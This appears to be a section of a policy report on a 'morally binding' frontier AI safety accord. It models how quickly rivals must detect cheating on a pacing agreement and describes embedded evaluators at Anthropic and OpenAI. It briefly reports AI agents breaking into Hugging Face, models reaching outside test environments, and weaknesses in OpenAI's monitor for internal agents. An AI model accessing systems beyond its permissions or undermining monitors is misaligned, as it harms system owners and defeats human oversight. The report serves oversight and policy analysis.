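The companies promised four layers of protection: internal controls on their models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by the board. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* Accord article describes the promises as voluntary but "morally binding". They had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out what each company then agreed to do:

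| Step | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Say how and when it will introduce technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet and check that it is keeping the Accord | End of January 2027 |

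The controls respond to the summer's incidents, including the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Some of these commitments are easy to check, such as hiring an auditor by New Year's Day, and each company's five co-signatories will be watching. The rest are looser. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies only "aim" to hold the board meetings. None of the dated commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's findings, show them to rivals or act on them. If an auditor concluded in February that a model was unsafe, the company could still release it in March without breaking any of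 the dated commitments.

A company that ignored the Accord would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but no penalty under the agreement. The FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers, so a signatory that falsely claimed to have an auditor would risk FTC action. A company that openly abandoned the promise would be harder to punish. The White House was considering whether to give the agreement legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Legal force would extend the duties to companies that had not signed, and would let a regulator fine any company that failed to meet them.

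### Does the Accord slow anyone down?

None of the announced commitments limits how fast a company may improve its models, how much computing power it may use or when it may release a product. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An auditor and a monitoring team cost a small fraction of what a large developer would lose in a six-week delay, which helps explain why six rivals could agree to the commitments so quickly.

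The Accord could still affect the race indirectly. If companies shared their auditors' findings, they could give each other the confidence they need to cooperate in an assurance game. The common deadlines also help, because no company has to go first. But a company learns very little about how fast its rival is moving from knowing that the rival has hired an auditor.

The Accord carries little antitrust risk because hiring an auditor does not restrict competition, but the government's role would not protect the signatories if they agreed to restrict it. Ferguson, who heads the FTC, is a vice chair of the task force and attended the December meeting where six companies settled on common dates. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to prop up petrol prices. The Supreme Court said that even tacit approval from officials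 would not have given the companies immunity. If the six AI companies used a task force meeting to agree on a three-month delay, the FTC might not object, but their subscribers could still sue.

The control standards due on 31 January are the part most likely to slow a company down. A company could write a standard that stops training whenever a model reaches outside its test environment. OpenAI paused its training for roughly that reason in July and again in September, so a strict standard would require what it has already done. A company could lawfully adopt such a rule by itself, but it would face the delays alone. If all six agreed to adopt it, they would all face delays, but they would need legal protection that Congress has not yet given them.

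## Checking that rivals keep an agreement

Companies that agreed to slow down would need both legal protection and a way to check whether their rivals were keeping the agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma at the start of this report, a company that goes fast while its rival is careful gets 5 instead of 3, but the two companies choose only once. Real developers deal with each other for years, so a company that cheats can lose its rivals' cooperation for good. Fear of that loss can sustain an agreement even without a fine, if rivals would notice cheating soon enough.

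### How long cheating can go unseen

Suppose two developers play the game every month. Each is careful until it discovers that the other has been fast, and from then on it is always fast. Cheating stays hidden for *k* months, during which the cheating developer gets 5 a month. After that, both get 1 a month. If both keep the agreement, each gets 3 every month.

Companies care less about distant months, partly because the agreement might collapse for some other reason first. Suppose each month counts for a fraction *δ* (the discount factor) of the month before, so that 3 points every month are worth 3/(1 − *δ*) in total. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when

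3/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 5(1 − *δ*ᵏ)/(1 − *δ*) + *δ*ᵏ/(1 − *δ*).

This simplifies to 3 ≥ 5 − 4*δ*ᵏ, or

*δ*ᵏ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

If *δ* is 0.9, the left side is 0.53 after six months and 0.48 after seven. The agreement therefore survives a six-month delay in detecting cheating, but not a seven-month one.

A monthly discount factor of 0.9 is low, making a point earned a year from now worth only 0.28 today. At 0.99, the companies could tolerate a delay of 68 months. But 0.9 may suit AI better than it would suit most industries, because it is roughly right for a company that sees a 10% chance each month that a new law, a foreign rival or a technical breakthrough will end the arrangement anyway.

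The calculation also assumes that a developer that cheats returns to an even race once its rival finds out. It might instead build a lead that nobody can close before it is caught, especially if its best model helps to build the next one. Suppose each month of undetected cheating brings a 10% chance of such a lead, and the lead is worth 5 a month for ever. The condition becomes *δ*ᵏ × 0.9ᵏ ≥ 0.5, and the longest tolerable delay falls from six months to three. The table gives the total value of cheating when *δ* is 0.9. Keeping the agreement is then worth 30.

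| Months before discovery | Cheating, no decisive lead | Cheating, 10% monthly chance of a decisive lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0 | 17.6 |
| 3 | 20.8 | 28.7 |
| 6 | 28.7 | 38.7 |
| 7 | 30.9 | 40.8 |
| 12 | 38.7 | 46.8 |

If a company that cheats has more than an even chance of winning permanently before anyone notices, the agreement fails no matter how patient the companies are, because retaliation comes too late to harm the winner.

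Inspectors can deter cheating without being certain to catch it. In the simple version of the game, a constant one-in-nine chance (about 11%) of detecting it each month is enough. When the game also includes the chance of a decisive lead, they need about 23%.

Inspectors may also accuse a company wrongly. If the chance of this is 2% each month, the chance of at least one false accusation within a year is about 22%, and under the rule above a single accusation ends cooperation permanently. Companies would probably want a hearing first, or a temporary response instead. Both weaken the deterrent against cheating, so companies would have to detect cheating faster to compensate.

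### What an agreement could limit

The delay depends on what the companies have agreed to limit, because some limits are far easier to observe than others.

| What the agreement limits | What outsiders can observe | What could stay hidden | How observable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model releases | Products on sale | Use inside the company or by selected partners | High |
| Computing power for training | Large data centres, chip purchases, electricity use | What the chips are computing | Moderate for large runs, low for small ones |
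| Use of AI in AI research | Very little | Which models researchers use, and for what | Low without inside access |
| Safety procedures | Published policies and test results | Whether staff follow the policies, and which results the company left out | Low to moderate |

Rivals would notice a forbidden release within hours. But a limit on releases would not stop a company from using its newest model internally to build a better one, which worried Amodei most. The waiting period he wants before companies do this belongs in the third row. Outsiders could not check whether a company had waited, but an inspector with access to its records could, by comparing the date when a model became usable with the date when researchers first used it.

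An agreement could also cap how fast models improve. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI proposed measuring this by perplexity and has since published figures for its models over time. Rivals would still have to trust OpenAI's scores for models that only its own staff can use.

### Chips, records and staff

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, looked for ways to check compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. They found six largely independent approaches, which rely on security features built into the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and people, including whistleblowers. Governments could eventually combine these approaches so that one would detect violations another missed. Many of the tools had not yet been built, or had not been tested against someone determined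 to cheat.

Data centres are the easiest place to begin because they are hard to hide. If 100,000 chips each need 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, the site draws 150 megawatts, about as much as 125,000 American homes. Inspectors could find a site of that size through satellite images, power contracts or chip sales, but these would not show whether the chips were being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. Testing new methods on small models also takes far less computing power, so a developer could continue much of its research without such a large site.

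Chips can provide more detail if they keep a secure record of their own activity. The record might show thousands of chips exchanging data in the pattern typical of a large training run. But it would not cover chips the company had not declared, and the company might disguise the pattern or split a run between sites. Location checks could show that registered chips were still where their owner said, but not what the chips were doing.

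Inspectors could also check a company's own training records without copying its secrets. During training, the company would regularly publish a digital fingerprint of its records, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. An inspector could later pick some steps at random and rerun them on a secure machine that reports only whether the results match. If the company had falsified 5% of the steps, rerunning 60 steps would give the inspector a 95% chance of catching at least one of the false ones. Such a check shows that the declared run happened as described, but it can't rule out a second, undeclared run.

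Traditional audits depend even more on what a company hands over. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, spent two months reviewing the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It received the unredacted report, 110 further pages and answers to more than 70 questions, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). That is a lot of material for judging one claim about risk, but an auditor checking whether a company has broken a pause has to look for documents the company would rather not disclose.

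Employees could fill this gap because some of them know what their company is really doing. Suppose 200 people know about a secret training run, and each has a 0.1% chance of reporting it in any month. The chance that at least one reports it is 18% a month, which would deter cheating in the simple game but not when a decisive lead is possible. If AI did more of the work and only 50 people knew, the chance would fall to 5%. Automated research therefore removes some of the witnesses as well as making cheating more tempting. Employees may also misunderstand a project, or keep quiet to protect valuable shares in the company.

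### Outside evaluators inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluators can combine several of these methods by reading records, talking to staff and watching a model during training. Amodei called them the key step for making any commitment on pacing verifiable. They can also find problems that a test of the finished model would miss. For example, the behaviour behind OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that final tests could not have caught it. Apollo has a stake in this argument because it wants to be an embedded evaluator.

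In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that assesses the capabilities and risks of frontier models. The six have company computers, desks, and about the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment team. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. The evaluators see that material and publish conclusions that the public can use.

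Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the internal design, or architecture, of its models. It withholds the architecture because evaluators also work with other companies and might leak it by accident, though it can approve exceptions when the information matters for judging a risk. 春夏冬 reports that the six evaluators also work separately from the rest of METR. This separation protects Anthropic's secrets, but it makes it harder for METR to compare Anthropic with OpenAI, which METR is also assessing. A joint agreement would require that comparison.

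METR does not need Anthropic's permission to publish. But Anthropic can require it to remove information in categories set in advance, and Anthropic decides what falls into them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can then tell readers what access it had and whether it thought the removals were justified. This is a clear improvement on some earlier work, such as METR's September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, when Anthropic could edit METR's summary before publication (METR, 2026).

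Anthropic defines an independent evaluator as one that holds no shares in the company and does not depend on it financially or operationally. METR, one of its evaluators, takes no payment from Anthropic. The consultancy Accenture, another evaluator, fits the definition less well because Anthropic pays it directly. Anthropic says funding for evaluators should eventually come from a pooled fund or the government, but neither source exists yet.

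### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had started a different investigation before the October announcement. Between 12 August and 29 October, its staff tried to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included around fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff also saw internal data on training, computing power and staffing, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models themselves, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

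On 5 November METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests and has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

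The result depends on how METR analyses the data. Other reasonable methods gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

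METR's assessment is the closest anyone has come to testing whether an outsider can measure a developer's pace. Suppose an agreement limited companies to 1.5 times the old rate. An estimate of 1.9 would suggest that Anthropic had broken it, but an analyst who preferred 1.4 could argue that the company had complied. Inspectors could use such estimates to spot a large breach, but they would struggle to prove a small one. The assessment also took eleven weeks, which is well within the six-month limit in the simple game but close to the three-month limit that applies if a cheat might gain a decisive lead. If faster progress doubled the monthly chance of such a lead from 10% to 20%, that limit would fall to two months.

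METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a broader right than it had under the October arrangement. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and an analysis of what might slow the research down. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster.

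It is reasonable for Anthropic to protect this information, since publishing a faster way to train models would speed up the race. But rivals would need the same information as evidence before they trusted an agreement. Without it, OpenAI would have to rely on METR's judgement, much as the public does now.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. It did so midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion on that check. An agreement to limit capability research would depend on knowing this division. A voluntary arrangement lets a company withdraw a check for any reason, so a real agreement would have to forbid companies from doing so.

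### The August risk report

METR also compared what Anthropic knew with what it had told the public. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version added that an overall speedup of more than a factor of 2 seemed plausible. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

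The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's own safety policy has a threshold at 2. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, crossing it requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that the increase plausibly come from AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

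Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, concluded that Anthropic had passed the threshold. Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had passed the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done.

In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In October, METR reviewed another section of the August report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. But it thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and little of it was due to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Anthropic had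 the right to block that review and did not change its conclusions. These are good signs that METR is willing to disagree with Anthropic, though so far it has mostly disputed the company's reasoning and not its claim that the present risk is low.

### OpenAI's narrower pilot

OpenAI is the only other developer known to have started an embedded programme. It announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's employee-like access, but the agreements' terms fall well short of that.

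| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Intended to continue | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to the company's own risk-assessment team | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected alignment tests |
| What the company can have removed | Information in categories set in advance | Confidential information | Any non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
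| Can the evaluator say how removals affected its work? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. Its staff can ask for more access, and will publish what they requested and what OpenAI refused. They can also give their complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. However, they cannot publish results about internal-only models. This is a serious limitation, because a company could break a pacing agreement using only models it never releases.

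Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will examine whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them. The team can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. An employee who wanted to warn an evaluator about a secret project would therefore have good reason to hesitate. The team can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it some other way. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such programmes exist yet and that it expects to deepen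 the relationships over time.

In its part of the programme, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. METR can set its own priorities within the access OpenAI allows. Bot Mutiny reports that in an earlier three-week exercise, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system that OpenAI had used to monitor its internal agents up to 21 July. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected working systems, but METR had not verified this.

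The other signatories of the White House Accord have promised to engage an outside auditor by the end of December, but that doesn't commit them to giving the auditor the same access as an employee. METR has worked with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, so at least some of the preparation has been done.

### Bank supervisors and dependent evaluators

Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors fits the job of checking AI developers. A bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so supervisors work inside it and can notice danger before the public has to pay for it. They also see confidential information about competing banks without passing it between them.

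Their powers are very different, though. As Karpf objected, banks must admit supervisors, whose agency can also order a bank to change its behaviour, while METR can only publish. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. He adds that METR would probably fail the independence rules for accountants, since some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them.

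Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic published its terms, which addressed some objections about access and publication but not those about power. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also relies on developers to let it use their models for free. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic had declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR disclosed all of this, which helps readers judge its reports, but it still depends on the companies.

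Companies can also reward an evaluator in ways that a ban on payment doesn't cover. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's part of the programme looks like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

Several changes would make evaluators less dependent on the companies they inspect. A levy on all frontier developers could fund them, and a public body could choose who inspects which company. Evaluators could accept a waiting period before taking a job at a developer they had inspected, and OpenAI's protocols already include cooling-off periods. The most important change would be a law requiring companies to admit evaluators, as Amodei has proposed, because a company could then no longer end an inspection by withdrawing its consent. The law would need penalties for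 obstruction, since a company could otherwise admit evaluators and tell them very little. Anthropic has set 15 December as its target for a proposal on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

### Secrets and antitrust law

Inspectors can protect trade secrets by reporting only what an agreement requires. Rivals would need to know whether a company had started a forbidden training run, but not how it trains its models. A shared evaluator could therefore tell each company whether the others had complied and keep the evidence confidential.

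A verdict without its evidence is hard to challenge, however, so resolving disputes would require someone with the authority to see everything. OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce sends the complete findings to a board committee, but that committee belongs to the foundation that controls the company. Congress would be more independent. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the evidence missing from METR's report. A regulator with secure facilities could obtain such evidence from every developer. It could also share the evidence with a second evaluator, which would reveal whether the first had been too lenient.

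Monitoring can create a more awkward problem under antitrust law. Economists use the same calculation about delay to predict which price-fixing cartels will last, because cartel members also have to catch anyone who secretly sells more than agreed. A court may therefore be suspicious when competitors set up a system to monitor each other's output. As Felstead explains, the monitoring terms that make a pause effective also help prove that the companies made an agreement. Leaving those terms out would make developers legally safer, but nobody could rely on the agreement.

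The present programmes avoid most of this risk because each company admits evaluators separately. But they can't yet verify a joint pause, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has accepted a common limit for the evaluators to check. The antitrust agencies could issue guidance on when shared monitoring is acceptable. Felstead considers a limit imposed by Congress the cleanest solution, but the least likely in the near term. If Congress instead permitted voluntary pauses, it could make the legal protection conditional on independent inspection, which the Banks–Schiff bill does not do.
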